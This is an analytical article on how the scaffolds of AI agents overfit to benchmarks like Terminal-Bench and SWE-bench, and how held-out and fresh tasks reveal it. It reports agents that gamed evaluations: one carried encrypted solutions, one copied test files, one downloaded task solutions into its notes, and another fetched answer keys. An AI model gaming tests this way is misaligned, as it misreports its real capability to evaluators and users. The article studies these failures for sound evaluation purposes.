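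Settings can also be fitted to a benchmark. In a simulation of magnetic spins, Opus 4.7 chose a way of using memory that sped up the smallest grid in Gallego's tests. The two larger grids became slightly slower, but the average improved and the search loop kept the change. On SWE-bench, Ding and colleagues found a rule about patch size that fits the benchmark's tasks.

Time limits probably have a similar effect. Terminus 2 lost many points on Terminal-Bench by running out of time, so a search under the same limits will tend to keep agents that wait less and run fewer checks. Those are the wrong choices for a user who can wait an hour for a correct result.

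Other edits are specific to the base model. In the Terminal-Bench study, Meta-Harness added code that repairs malformed tool calls, such as when the model gives a command's duration as text instead of a number. This can help on any task, but only with a model that makes this mistake. The check that Hao and colleagues' optimizer added for agents that commit their changes too early likewise helps only if the model has that habit. Both edits would look like general improvements in a test on new tasks with the same model, but they might be useless after the next model upgrade.

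### A repair that is general

The same Meta-Harness scaffold contains a general repair. A terminal gives no clear signal that a command has finished, so after each command the seed scaffold types a second one that prints a marker such as `__CMDEND__7__`. When the marker appears, the scaffold can move on without waiting the full time the model requested. The seed recognized markers with a simple text search. Meta-Harness replaced this with a pattern match and added code to handle leftover marker fragments, which could otherwise end up in the output the model reads. Any agent that works through a terminal needs to know when a command has finished, and nothing in the new code refers to a particular task.

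The edits from RELAI-VCL, the third optimizer in that study, are harder to classify. It added a step that looks for checking scripts and runs checks before the agent can declare a task complete, and a later version extends the search to absolute paths under `/tests/`. The scaffold doesn't mention specific tasks or contain expected outputs, and running the available tests before finishing is sound practice in a code repository. But searching a fixed place for a checker suits a benchmark where every task has one, and someone who asks an agent to configure a company's server may not have a script like that.

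### Two rounds of search on Terminal-Bench

Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi tested whether the gains from one round of search last when new tasks arrive, and whether a second round can add to them. All three work for RELAI, whose product, RELAI-VCL, performed best.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 30 tasks labeled hard. The first phase used the 12 with a 900-second time limit, and the second added the 10 with an 1,800-second limit. Every optimizer started from the same seed scaffold, a variant of Terminus 2 with GPT-5.5 as the base model. GEPA could edit only the prompt and Meta-Harness only the code, while RELAI-VCL could edit both, along with tools and memory. A version of GEPA that could also edit code never produced a valid candidate.

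Each optimizer had 200 rollouts to improve the agent on the first 12 tasks. Wang and colleagues then tested the result on those 12 tasks and on all 22. After that, each optimizer had another 200 rollouts, this time on all 22 tasks, followed by a final test. Every test consisted of two trials per task. The paper gives percentages, which correspond to these numbers of successes:

| Agent | First 12 tasks (24 trials) | 10 new tasks (20 trials) | All 22 tasks (44 trials) | All 22 after second round (44 trials) |
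|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed scaffold | 15 | 10 | 25 | 25 (no search) |
| GEPA | 17 | 7 | 24 | 32 |
| Meta-Harness | 16 | 14 | 30 | 26 |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 | 13 | 32 | 34 |

The paper doesn't list the new tasks separately for every agent, so the new-task column is the difference between the columns on either side of it. For RELAI-VCL, this difference matches the 65% that the paper reports.

Wang and colleagues report that GEPA's agent transferred worse than the baseline, with a success rate of 54.5% against 56.8%. The difference is one success (24 against 25), and 12 of the 22 tasks were ones GEPA had just used for tuning. The new tasks alone are a better test, and on those GEPA's agent succeeded 7 times and the baseline 10 times. If the trials were independent, two equally good agents would differ by at least this much about half the time (by Fisher's exact test). The study therefore doesn't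 show that GEPA's longer prompt hurt performance on new tasks, but there is no sign that it helped either. That is what one would expect, since the prompt's 98 extra lines largely concern three other tasks.

Meta-Harness did best on the new tasks, with 14 successes to RELAI-VCL's 13. The paper credits RELAI-VCL with the strongest transfer because its transfer score covers all 22 tasks, including the 12 RELAI-VCL had tuned for, where it was three successes ahead. By the same test, a gap as large as the one between Meta-Harness and GEPA, 14 against 7, would arise by chance roughly 6% of the time. That gap also fits what the two optimizers wrote, since Meta-Harness repaired the terminal handling while GEPA collected notes on individual tasks. But Meta-Harness gained one success on the tasks it had tuned for and four on tasks it had never seen. Overfitting can't produce that pattern, so differences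 of a few successes are probably noise here.

After the second round, GEPA's prompt was 195 lines long. It kept the three old lessons and added two more, one of which lists text that a checker expects in the program's output. GEPA's agent rose from 24 to 32 successes, but by then all 22 tasks were in the search set, so no new tasks remained to test how much of the gain would carry over. Meta-Harness fell from 30 to 26. Every candidate from its second round scored worse than its existing agent, yet one of them was the scaffold used in the final test.

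Wang and colleagues attribute RELAI-VCL's success to a rule that rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already solve. The rule is sensible, but this study is weak evidence for it. RELAI-VCL could also change more parts of the scaffold than its competitors, each optimizer ran only once, and the final lead over GEPA was two successes in 44 trials.

### Agents built from a few examples

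*AgentSWE* covers many more kinds of work, and its gaps are much larger. In one experiment, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash built agents for ten different requirements, from translating scientific papers to proving theorems. The last development scores averaged 70.3 out of 100, and the held-out scores averaged 31.5. On theorem proving, the agent scored 100 on the two examples and 16.7 on the held-out cases. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol built the database agent three times. Two of the builds scored 99 on the examples but 11.0 and 6.5 on the held-out cases.

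Overfitting explains only part of these gaps. The held-out cases deliberately test parts of the requirement that the examples leave out, so an agent can fail them because the builder never implemented a feature. A third of the held-out runs in the ten-requirement experiment produced no valid result.

Five other tasks allow a cleaner comparison. In each, the builder improves a working agent on an existing benchmark, and the development and held-out tasks come from the same pool, so neither set should be systematically harder. Across 25 runs, the selected agents gained 13.1 points on the development tasks and 1.8 on the held-out ones. Some of the difference is luck, since the best of up to five versions was selected using only 10 to 50 tasks. But Wang, Qian and colleagues read the agents' code and the builders' records, and found changes specialized to the development tasks in 14 of the 25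 runs.

Some of the gains remained. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised the held-out score from 18 to 46. The first version of its agent had scored zero on every task because it left out an authorization header that the seed scaffold always sent. The builder restored the header, made the agent accept more forms of response, and revised its research strategy. Restoring the header only fixed the builder's own mistake, so the improvement over the seed must come from the other changes.

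Would more examples help? Wang, Qian and colleagues varied their number for two of the requirements, with three builds per condition and the same four held-out cases throughout:

| Requirement | No examples | 2 examples | 4 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating scientific PDFs | 0.0 | 34.3 | 33.2 |
| Turning documents into slides | 4.2 | 33.5 | 15.2 |

The first two examples clearly helped, if only by letting the builder check whether its agent ran. Two more brought no further gain, and the score on slides fell by half. This drop could easily be chance, because each condition had only three builds and scores varied widely between builds. For PDF translation with four examples, the standard deviation was 28.8 points. The experiment also stops at four examples, so it can't show whether a search set of fifty or a hundred tasks would force a builder to find more general solutions.

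### Is overfitting in code easy to see?

People can read a scaffold's text, so an audit can reveal some of its overfitting, though not all. They can't detect overfitting by reading a neural network's weights. The simplest audit, a string search, catches the most obvious cases. A search for task names would find GEPA's lessons. In the kernel study, a search for branches that test configuration values finds every winner that used an explicit branch of this kind, before anyone runs a held-out test.

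A string search also flags harmless code. On one hashing task, Opus 4.7 wrote separate code for each of the three sizes given in the task description and tuned all three equally. The kernel was still 1.06 times as fast as the seed on the held-out size. Code like this is a problem only if it neglects the unmeasured cases, which a string search can't detect.

It also misses a lot. For one type of multiplication, Opus 4.7 rewrote a shared routine to use small lookup tables. In the measured configurations, each thread contains three copies of the routine, and the kernel ran 2.10 times as fast as the seed. The held-out configuration needs fifteen copies, which no longer fit into the chip's fast registers, and the kernel ran at only 0.34 times the seed's speed. The code has no new branch and no suspicious constant, and the model's reasoning never mentions the held-out configuration. Gemini's kernel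 for another task fails because one constant is off by 5 in about 8.6 billion. A careful reader could find that error only by redoing the arithmetic.

A scaffold can also contain a rule that is specific to the benchmark but not to any one task. *Bad Genius* (2026) gives the example of an agent that always searches one document channel first, because the benchmark's evidence happens to be there more often. Bans on task names and file names don't prevent such a rule, and it keeps working on held-out tasks from the same benchmark. The LiveMath shortcut is such a rule. *Bad Genius* therefore changes the regularity in the benchmark that the rule relies on, keeps the scaffold fixed, and measures how much of the gain remains.

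An agent may also find benchmark answers while it runs, even if the scaffold's text doesn't contain them. *Evo-Bench* (2026) scans the output of web and shell tools for known answer keys and benchmark files. Because pattern matching alone proved too unreliable, it also uses a language model to read the complete records of both the optimizer and the agent. This audit found affected trials for one model, MiniMax M3, and *Evo-Bench* set the scores of those trials to zero.

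Ding and colleagues go a step beyond reading. An analysis agent looks through the scaffold for shortcuts, disables the ones it finds while leaving everything else in place, and runs the scaffold again, with a person checking the proposed changes. The estimate of overfitting is then

O = S(discovered scaffold) − S(same scaffold with the shortcuts disabled)

where S is the score on the search set. They applied this to 25 combinations of search system, benchmark and base model. In the 21 with a statistically significant gain, detected shortcuts accounted for 54% of the gain on average. The average depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks, because nearly everything on ALFWorld was a shortcut, while on SWE-bench the audit found overfitting in only one of five cases.

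The 54% is a lower bound, since the method can only remove what the audit has found. On SWE-bench, Meta-Harness raised the search-set score by 8.3 and 12.5 points for two of the base models, and the audit found no shortcuts. Yet both scaffolds did worse than the seed on held-out tasks. The audit may have missed something, or the gains may have been partly selection luck.

When a search picks a candidate that scored well by luck, nothing in the scaffold's text shows it. A lack of improvement on new tasks is therefore not enough to show that the search wrote task-specific shortcuts into the scaffold. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) found no significant gain on unseen Terminal-Bench tasks and took this as a sign of such shortcuts, but picking a lucky candidate would give the same result.

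## How hand-built scaffolds are tuned to public leaderboards, and what fresh tasks show

An engineering team that tunes a scaffold to a public leaderboard runs much the same search as an automated optimizer. Optimizers usually log every candidate with its score, but teams rarely publish the versions they dropped, so the evidence comes mainly from other sources. These are the teams' own accounts, checks of submissions by leaderboard organizers, and tests on tasks that didn't exist when the teams built their agents.

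### From 25% to 81.8% on Terminal-Bench

ForgeCode's developers liked using their coding agent day to day and expected it to do well on Terminal-Bench 2.0. According to ForgeCode's *Benchmarks Don't Matter — Until They Do (Part 1)*, the agent solved about 25% of the tasks. The team sorted the failures by type, changed the scaffold to fix them, and reran the benchmark. ForgeCode's *Benchmarks Don't Matter — Until They Do (Part 2)* describes the last round.

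| Main changes | Score afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (agent built for interactive use) | about 25% |
| No questions to the user, better tool names, small tests of tool use | about 38% |
| Compulsory to-do list | 66% |
| Subagents for simple work, less reasoning after the planning stage | 78.4% |
| Simpler tool formats, compulsory final check | 81.8% |

At first the agent failed tasks because it stopped to ask questions when no user was there to answer. The team added a separate evaluation mode in which the agent assumes reasonable defaults and continues. It also renamed two inputs of the editing tool to `old_string` and `new_string`, names that appear often in models' training data, and the model made fewer mistakes with the tool. The largest gain came with the to-do list. The model could always keep one but often didn't, and then it repeated or skipped steps.

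The next changes dealt with the time limit, because a task that exceeds it counts as failed. The scaffold lets the model reason at length for the first ten messages and whenever it checks its work, but only briefly otherwise. The team chose ten by looking at how Terminal-Bench tasks unfold, so this setting is fitted to the benchmark. Someone with no time limit would probably want more reasoning throughout. The better input names, however, should help on almost any file-editing task.

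ForgeCode argues that its fixes generalize because they work with several base models. But every score in the table comes from the same 89 tasks, so the scores don't show whether the fixes help on other tasks. They also don't show how much each change contributed, because the posts name the base model only for the last two scores, and it changed between them. The first used Gemini 3.1 Pro, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both reached 81.8% in the second. A better comparison is with Google's own result for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 68.5%, about 10 points below ForgeCode's score with the same model.

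Many of the fixes in the last round addressed habits of GPT-5.4. When a file is long, ForgeCode shows the model only the first 2,000 lines and the total line count. Opus 4.6 inferred from the total that there was more to read, but GPT-5.4 often carried on as if it had seen the whole file. Adding a plain sentence that said how many lines were missing solved the problem. GPT-5.4 also made fewer errors when a tool's description listed the required inputs first. The most useful change was requiring the model to list the evidence that the task is complete before it can stop. Asking it to verify its work hadn't had the same effect.

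### Retries, fallbacks and final checks

When Warp took first place in June 2025, 9 points above the previous best, Terminal-Bench (2025) reported that the company had "hill-climbed" the benchmark, meaning it improved its score step by step.

Warp also tuned how its agent handles failed attempts on SWE-bench Verified. Warp found that retrying with the same model often failed again, so it switched to a chain of fallback models. The chain that worked best in its SWE-bench evaluation started with Claude 4 Sonnet, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1. Choosing a configuration this way inflates the score for the same reason that keeping the top candidate of an automated search does.

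In a later submission, Warp's agent writes several patches for each task and picks the most promising one. Warp says this smooths out random variation and doesn't change what the agent can do. Picking still raises the average score whenever the agent does it better than at random. This isn't overfitting, because the agent can do the same on any new task, but it takes more computation than writing a single patch.

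Terminus-KIRA is a modified version of the plain scaffold Terminus 2. According to the project's description, reposted on agskills.dev, the model calls tools through the provider's own interface instead of writing commands as text that the scaffold has to parse. It can also look at images, spends less time waiting for commands to finish, and has to pass a better check before it declares a task complete. The scores are 75.5% with Codex 5.3, 75.7% with Opus 4.6 and 74.8% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The similar scores with models from three companies suggest that the changes don't depend on the quirks of one model. As with ForgeCode, the scores don't measure performance on other tasks.

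ForgeCode, Terminus-KIRA and the optimizer RELAI-VCL all ended up with a check before the agent finishes. This may be because models tend to stop too early on any kind of work. It may also be because Terminal-Bench grades only the final state, so an agent is not penalized for checking again as long as it has time left.

### Competition as a second search

A team can count the versions it tried, but not those that other teams tried. Codesota's *Terminal-Bench 2*, a copy of the leaderboard from 27 April 2026, lists 124 entries. Most readers look at the top entry, which is the best of many scores that are all partly luck.

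Suppose ten teams build equally good scaffolds without looking at the tasks, and each submits one run with five rollouts per task. Each team's score is an unbiased estimate. With as many coin-flip tasks as in the earlier example, luck in the rollouts has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so the highest score will be about 2 points too high on average. Some scaffolds will also happen to suit these 89 tasks better than others, which inflates the winning score further. This inflation occurs even though nobody tuned anything to the benchmark, and no team could find the error in its own records. On the actual leaderboard, the top two entries had 82.0% ± 2.2 and 81.8% ± 2.0, so we can't tell from these scores which was better.

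Real teams also build on the code and blog posts that earlier winners publish. This spreads good ideas, but it can also spread ideas that only suit the benchmark. A team that adopts a trick because it worked for the leader is using information from the test tasks, even if it has never read a trace itself.

Some teams may also report their luckiest run. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce published results on two agent benchmarks. Many published scores were higher than the best of the paper's five runs, while some published baselines were lower than the worst. Small differences in setup could also explain these gaps, but random variation alone would rarely produce them.

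### Agents that contained or fetched the answers

The agent STeP is an early example of a scaffold built around its benchmark, WebArena, which has 812 tasks on copies of six websites. When Kapoor and colleagues examined the leaderboard, STeP was first with 35.8%, more than 10 points ahead of the next agent. Its developers had written fixed procedures for the kinds of tasks in the benchmark. For example, several tasks on the copy of Reddit require the agent to open a user's profile, which STeP does by adding `/user/` and the username to the site's address. This method would fail if the site changed its address format.

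STeP openly set out to show how to combine procedures for tasks known in advance, and its design suits that purpose. But a reader of the leaderboard would take its 35.8% as a measure of how well the agent handles websites in general, not just the known tasks. WebArena had no held-out tasks that could have shown the difference. Of the 33 agent benchmarks in the same survey, 17 had no held-out set and no stated plan to add one.

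Test information can also get into a scaffold by mistake. In a later project, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran 21,730 rollouts with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. For the airline part of TAU-bench, which tests customer-service agents, they first used a few-shot scaffold, which puts worked examples into the prompt. After they had paid for the runs, an automated analysis of the logs found data leakage that the scores alone hadn't revealed, and they excluded the scaffold's results.

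On Terminal-Bench, the organizers found several cases. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) explains that all entrants must work under the same time limits. An agent called OB-1 had used different ones. Its developers said that they hadn't known this was against the rules, and OB-1 returned to first place after they resubmitted with the correct limits. A later notice from Terminal-Bench lists more serious cases:

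- OB-1's program contained encrypted solutions. The organizers removed it from the leaderboard, and its developers apologized publicly.
- An agent called Pilot copied each task's test files into its working environment. Its developers called this an accident, and the organizers removed the entry but invited them to resubmit.
- ForgeCode's agent starts each task by writing a file of notes for itself. In several trials it downloaded the task's solution from the internet and put it in the notes. The organizers changed the scores of those trials to 0.

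The organizers now require a full record of every successful trial, and a language model reads these records to look for such cases.

Lee and colleagues, who developed Meta-Harness, could not reproduce ForgeCode's 81.8% from its public code. One likely reason is that the public code leaves out ForgeCode Services, a layer that picks likely starting files, corrects tool calls and enforces the to-do list. This layer is free to use but not open source. ForgeCode reported that its earlier 78.4% result depended on the layer, and the 81.8% result presumably used it too.

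The downloaded solutions probably explain much less. Codesota's *ForgeCode / Claude Opus 4.6* lists this combination at 79.8% in April 2026, 2 points lower than the team had announced. With five rollouts on each of 89 tasks, that is about nine trials out of 445. The page gives no reason for the change, but the organizers' correction would explain it. ForgeCode's score with GPT-5.4 was still 81.8% on the same date.

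### Lower scores on new GitHub issues

If teams have tuned their scaffolds to one set of tasks, their agents should do worse on new tasks of the same kind. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces SWE-bench-Live, a benchmark that makes it possible to test this. It has the same format as SWE-bench, but the 1,319 tasks in its first release come from issues from January 2024 to April 2025, in 93 Python repositories. Software collects the issues, sets up a container for each one and checks the tests, so the project can add tasks regularly without much human work.

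The best agent tested, OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 19.25% of the new tasks. Leading agents scored above 60% on SWE-bench Verified at the time, but many leaderboard entries used extra attempts, so Zhang and colleagues ran the same agent on SWE-bench Verified with the same settings. It solved 43.20%, which is the fair baseline, and the drop from there to 19.25% is still large.

They suspected overfitting to SWE-bench, so they compared the agent's results on the new tasks by repository. It solved 22.96% of the 216 tasks from repositories that are also in SWE-bench, and 18.89% of the 1,103 tasks from other repositories. The other repositories are smaller, averaging 68,000 lines of code against 223,000, so one might have expected their tasks to be easier.

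This is weak evidence. If the tasks were independent, a gap of at least 4 points would arise by chance about 19% of the time, and they aren't quite independent, since 210 of the 216 come from four projects. Even if the gap is real, it may have nothing to do with the scaffold. The repositories in SWE-bench are well known, and the base model has probably seen more code and discussion about them in training.

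The new tasks may also be harder. The same agent solved 48% of the tasks that need fewer than five changed lines in one file, but less than 10% of those that need changes to three or more files. A moderate difference in typical fix size could therefore cause a large drop in the score. Human reviewers removed many tasks with unfair tests or vague descriptions from SWE-bench Verified. The checks on SWE-bench-Live are automatic, so it may contain more tasks that an agent can't be expected to solve because their tests require something that isn't in the issue.

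### A similar drop with a fixed scaffold

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025), another benchmark with new GitHub tasks, was designed to compare base models. The team runs every model in one minimal scaffold with the same prompts, because elaborate scaffolds with retries and many samples make it hard to see what the model contributes, and developers often tune these scaffolds on SWE-bench tasks. They run the models themselves because nobody can easily check whether a pass@1 score reported by another team comes from a single attempt. Results also vary too much between runs to rely on one, so SWE-rebench averages five.

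Even in this scaffold, the models they compared did worse on new tasks than on SWE-bench Verified. These are five of the seven:

| Base model | SWE-bench Verified | Tasks from March–April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 35.2% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 9.3% |

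The newer DeepSeek model lost almost half of its score with a simple general-purpose scaffold, so elaborate scaffold tuning can't be the reason. The drop on SWE-bench-Live was only slightly larger in relative terms, so it can also be explained without scaffold tuning. Tuning may still have had an effect there, but we can't tell from the drop how large it was.

The scores in the two DeepSeek rows may reflect contamination. The newer version was 4.5 points ahead on SWE-bench Verified but 0.6 points behind on the tasks from March and April. Harder tasks would shrink a lead but wouldn't normally remove it. However, the newer version was 2.6 points ahead on SWE-rebench tasks from January 2025, so the lost lead may be noise.

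Task quality is a problem here too. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a language model to label whether a task's tests are fair. Its labels matched those of human reviewers in 67% of cases, while always giving the more common answer would have matched in 56%. They acknowledge that some tasks may be impossible to solve from the issue text.

On a newer set of SWE-rebench tasks, drawn from issues filed in January and February 2026, the scores of leading models spanned nearly six points, though these models all score around 80% on SWE-bench Verified. The same update removed the scaffold's 80-step limit and the worked examples in its prompt. Every model in one edition still uses the same scaffold, but it changed between editions, so a score from 2026 isn't directly comparable with one from 2025.

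### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the slowdown came from the models or the tasks, so at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved reliably in 64 attempts.

They found serious problems in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution could implement differently. To pass one task, for instance, a program must contain a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue doesn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The remaining 5.1% had other defects.

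The flawed tasks make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500. An agent that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%, only 3 points above the best result at the time.

A model can still pass such a task if it remembers the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. On one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter of this name around version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about the benchmark for up to 15 turns per task to draw out what they remembered. All three could reproduce original fixes or exact details of the descriptions for some tasks.

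Both reasons concern the tasks and the base models, not the scaffolds, so the retirement of SWE-bench Verified is not evidence that teams overfitted their scaffolds to it. It does show that a high score on the benchmark can come from several sources, which makes any effect of scaffold tuning harder to measure.

OpenAI has since withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review with AI agents then found that 27.4% of the tasks were broken, and a review by engineers found 34.1%. Even by the lower figure, an agent that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. This is possible because some of the broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass. Morph, a software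 vendor, reports that a validated version with 642 tasks came out in September 2026.

Faulty tasks can also distort comparisons between scaffolds. Harbor reports that when the Terminal-Bench team repaired 28 of its 89 tasks, the score of Claude Code with Opus 4.6 rose by 12.1 points without any change to the agent. Eight of the repaired tasks had allowed too little time or computing power for at least one valid solution. A team that tunes its scaffold on such tasks may learn to work around the defects, and would then lose part of its lead over an untuned scaffold when the tasks are repaired. The repairs seem to have had little effect on the ranking, though. *Benchmarks as Software* reports a rank correlation of 0.958 between the rankings of 19 agents before and after the repairs.

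### How to measure the effect of tuning

A drop on new tasks can come from scaffold tuning, contamination or harder tasks. To isolate the first, one needs two scaffolds with the same base model: a tuned scaffold T and a plain scaffold P, such as the version from before the tuning. Both have to run on the old tasks and on the new ones. The quantity of interest is the difference between the two leads:

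adaptation gap = [S_old(T) − S_old(P)] − [S_new(T) − S_new(P)]

The adaptation gap is how much tuning raises the score on the old tasks, which were used for tuning, minus how much it raises the score on new tasks, which were not. If the base model has memorized the old tasks, both the tuned and untuned scaffolds score higher on them, and if the new tasks are harder, both score lower on those. These effects roughly cancel out in the subtraction. Suppose the tuned scaffold beats the untuned one by 60% to 45% on the old tasks and by 40% to 25% on the new ones. Both scores fell by 20 points, but tuning added 15 points each time, so the adaptation gap is zero.

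The cancellation isn't perfect. If the new tasks are so hard that both scaffolds score close to zero, the lead will shrink even without overfitting. A tuned scaffold may also get the model to use more of what it remembers, for example by making more attempts. The new tasks should therefore be about as hard as the old ones and should have appeared after the base model's training ended.

Neither SWE-bench-Live nor SWE-rebench used this design. SWE-rebench uses only one scaffold, and Zhang and colleagues ran only one of their agents on both sets of tasks. However, they tested three scaffolds on 300 of the new tasks, and those results can be roughly compared with the older ones that Guo and colleagues collected. With GPT-4o, Agentless led SWE-agent by 15.6 points on SWE-bench Verified but by only 1.7 points on the new tasks (11.7% against 10.0%).

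Overfitting would look like this, but a simpler explanation is that Zhang and colleagues tested a weaker version of Agentless. They had it write only one patch instead of the usual many, because the full procedure would have required a lot of extra engineering. This version would have lost much of its lead on the old tasks too. The low scores on the new tasks also leave less room for a lead.

ForgeCode would suit a proper test because its team went through several distinct versions. Someone could run the version that scored 25% and the one that scored 78.4% with the same model on new terminal tasks. Terminal-Bench 3.0 may be too hard for this. Terminal-Bench reports that Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code scores 83.8% on version 2.1 but 33.8% on the intentionally harder version 3.0, and an older model might solve very little. Version 3.0 also started with only 74 tasks. With five rollouts per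 task and the assumptions from the earlier calculation, the difference between two scaffolds would have to be about 12 points to show up reliably.

### Hidden tasks, submission limits and new tasks

The most direct way to prevent tuning to the test is to keep the test tasks secret. Kapoor and colleagues recommend this for agent benchmarks in particular, because a developer can write what they know about the tasks into the scaffold. When the tasks are hidden, a team can't read its agent's failures and learns only what the organizers publish.

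Secrecy has drawbacks, however. The organizers have to run every agent themselves, which can be expensive. If an agent uses a commercial model, the tasks also go to that model's provider during the test. And outsiders can't find mistakes in tasks they can't see, so defects might remain for years. Many of the repairs in Terminal-Bench 2.1, by contrast, started with user reports, and according to Harbor, work by the company Z.AI contributed to 11 of the 28.

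Even when the tasks are hidden, every published score reveals a little about the test. Limiting submissions slows this leak, and a mechanism such as the Ladder slows it further by publishing only clear improvements. But limits do little when the tasks are public, as on Terminal-Bench, because a team can try a hundred versions on its own computers and submit the best one. A limit per team also doesn't affect selection among teams, since fifty teams with one submission each still have fifty chances at a lucky score.

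The third option is to replace the tasks regularly. Terminal-Bench now has numbered releases, like software. Version 4.0 removed eight tasks, two because all the latest models always solved them and two because solutions had become public. It also repaired 19 tasks and gave every task an eight-hour time limit, which the best models rarely or never reach. With so much time, a setting like ForgeCode's, which reduces reasoning after ten messages, should help little and may do harm.

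When a new release changes the tasks or time limits, old scores are no longer comparable with new ones, and someone has to pay to rerun the agents. Terminal-Bench's version 2.1 leaderboard at one point listed only 13 entries, compared with 124 for version 2.0. The top five all used either a model developer's own scaffold or Terminus 2, so they don't show how well the other scaffolds that led the old leaderboard do on the repaired tasks.

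Automatic collection can supply more tasks, but it favours projects that are easy to install. For SWE-rebench, Badertdinov and colleagues got a working setup for at least one task in only 31% of repositories. New tasks are a held-out test set for a scaffold finished before their release, but once a team reads its failures on them and changes the scaffold, the tasks become part of the team's search set.

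## Which tasks the published search systems were tuned and tested on

Researchers running an automated search can hold out some of a benchmark's existing tasks instead of waiting for new ones. Practice varied across six well-known search systems, and Meta-Harness held out tasks in two experiments but not in a third.

### How the six systems search

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) introduced Meta Agent Search, in which GPT-4 writes agents as Python functions. The search starts from an archive of common hand-written designs, such as step-by-step reasoning or a vote over several answers. In each of 25 to 30 rounds, GPT-4 reads the archive, proposes an agent unlike those in it, and checks the code twice. The system then scores the new agent on validation questions and adds it to the archive, whatever its score.

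*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) organizes its search as a tree in which each node is a complete workflow, meaning a fixed program of model calls. Claude 3.5 Sonnet creates each new workflow by making one change to a promising earlier one. The system runs every new workflow five times on validation problems and records whether the change helped, so later rounds can avoid edits that failed.

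In two other systems the agent improves itself, so the optimizer and the agent are the same program. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) presents SICA, which edits its own code and runs a set of coding benchmarks. The best version so far then writes the next edit. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) presents a system that keeps an archive of versions and sometimes continues from a weaker one, in case it leads to a better one later.

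Meta-Harness keeps a folder for every candidate with its code, scores and traces. The optimizer, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, looks through these folders with ordinary command-line tools and can build on any earlier candidate. Lee and colleagues found that it opened a median of 82 files per round on Terminal-Bench, about as many code files as traces. A quick test removes candidates that don't run, and the rest get a full evaluation.

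*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) splits the scaffold into seven types of files, such as tools, memory and prompts. In each of ten rounds, the agent attempts every task twice, a second agent writes a report on each task, and a third edits the files. For each edit, the third agent has to name the tasks it expects to fix and those it might break. The system compares these predictions with the next round's results and reverts edits that didn't work.

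The table shows which tasks guided each search and which tasks produced its main score, along with the main baseline in the comparison.

| System | Tasks that guided the search | Tasks behind the main score | Score | Main baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Agent Search, puzzles | 20 ARC puzzles | 60 other ARC puzzles | 13.7% | 8.0% (vote over several answers) |
| Meta Agent Search, mathematics | Validation questions | Separate test questions | 53.4% | 39.0% (debate between models) |
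| AFlow | Part of 20% of six benchmarks | The other 80% | 80.3% | 76.0% (vote over several answers) |
| SICA | Subset of SWE-bench Verified and other coding tasks | The same subset | 53% | 17% (its own first version) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Up to 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified | The same 200 | 50.0% | 51.0% (OpenHands) |
| Meta-Harness, text classification | Search examples from three datasets | Separate test examples | 48.6% | 40.9% (ACE, hand-built) |
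| Meta-Harness, mathematics | 250 olympiad problems | 200 other problems | 38.8% | 38.1% (retrieval by meaning) |
| Meta-Harness, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | All 89 tasks | The same 89 | 76.4% | 74.7% (Terminus-KIRA) |
| Agentic Harness Engineering | All 89 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks | The same 89 | 77.0% | 72.3% (another automated search) |

For Meta-Harness on Terminal-Bench, the table lists Terminus-KIRA because the search built on it. Two other hand-built scaffolds, Capy (75.3%) and ForgeCode (81.8%), scored higher than Terminus-KIRA with Opus 4.6.

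### Separate questions for the final test

ARC, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, consists of static grid puzzles. Hu and colleagues kept 60 puzzles out of the search, then tested every discovered agent on them and picked the three with the best accuracy for a comparison across base models. The 60 puzzles therefore served as a validation set in that comparison, and the 13.7% is the highest of about 25 scores. Its margin of error of 3.9 points corresponds to a standard deviation of 2 points, so if all the agents were equally good, the top score would be about 4 points too high. The lead over the best baseline is 5.7 points. Some agents probably were better than others, in which case the overstatement is smaller and part of the lead is real.

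The leads over the best hand-written design are 14.4 points on mathematics and 13.6 on reading comprehension, too large for this kind of luck to explain. The leads are only 3.0 points on science questions and 3.7 on a mixed exam, where every score has a margin of error of about 3 points.

Zhang and colleagues split AFlow's problems at random, then ran an empty workflow five times on the validation problems and kept only those where the score varied a lot. This makes sense, because a problem that every workflow solves doesn't help compare them. It also selects the problems where the score depends most on luck, which is one reason to run each candidate five times. The optimizer sees the expected answers to the validation problems, so scores on them would mean little without a separate test.

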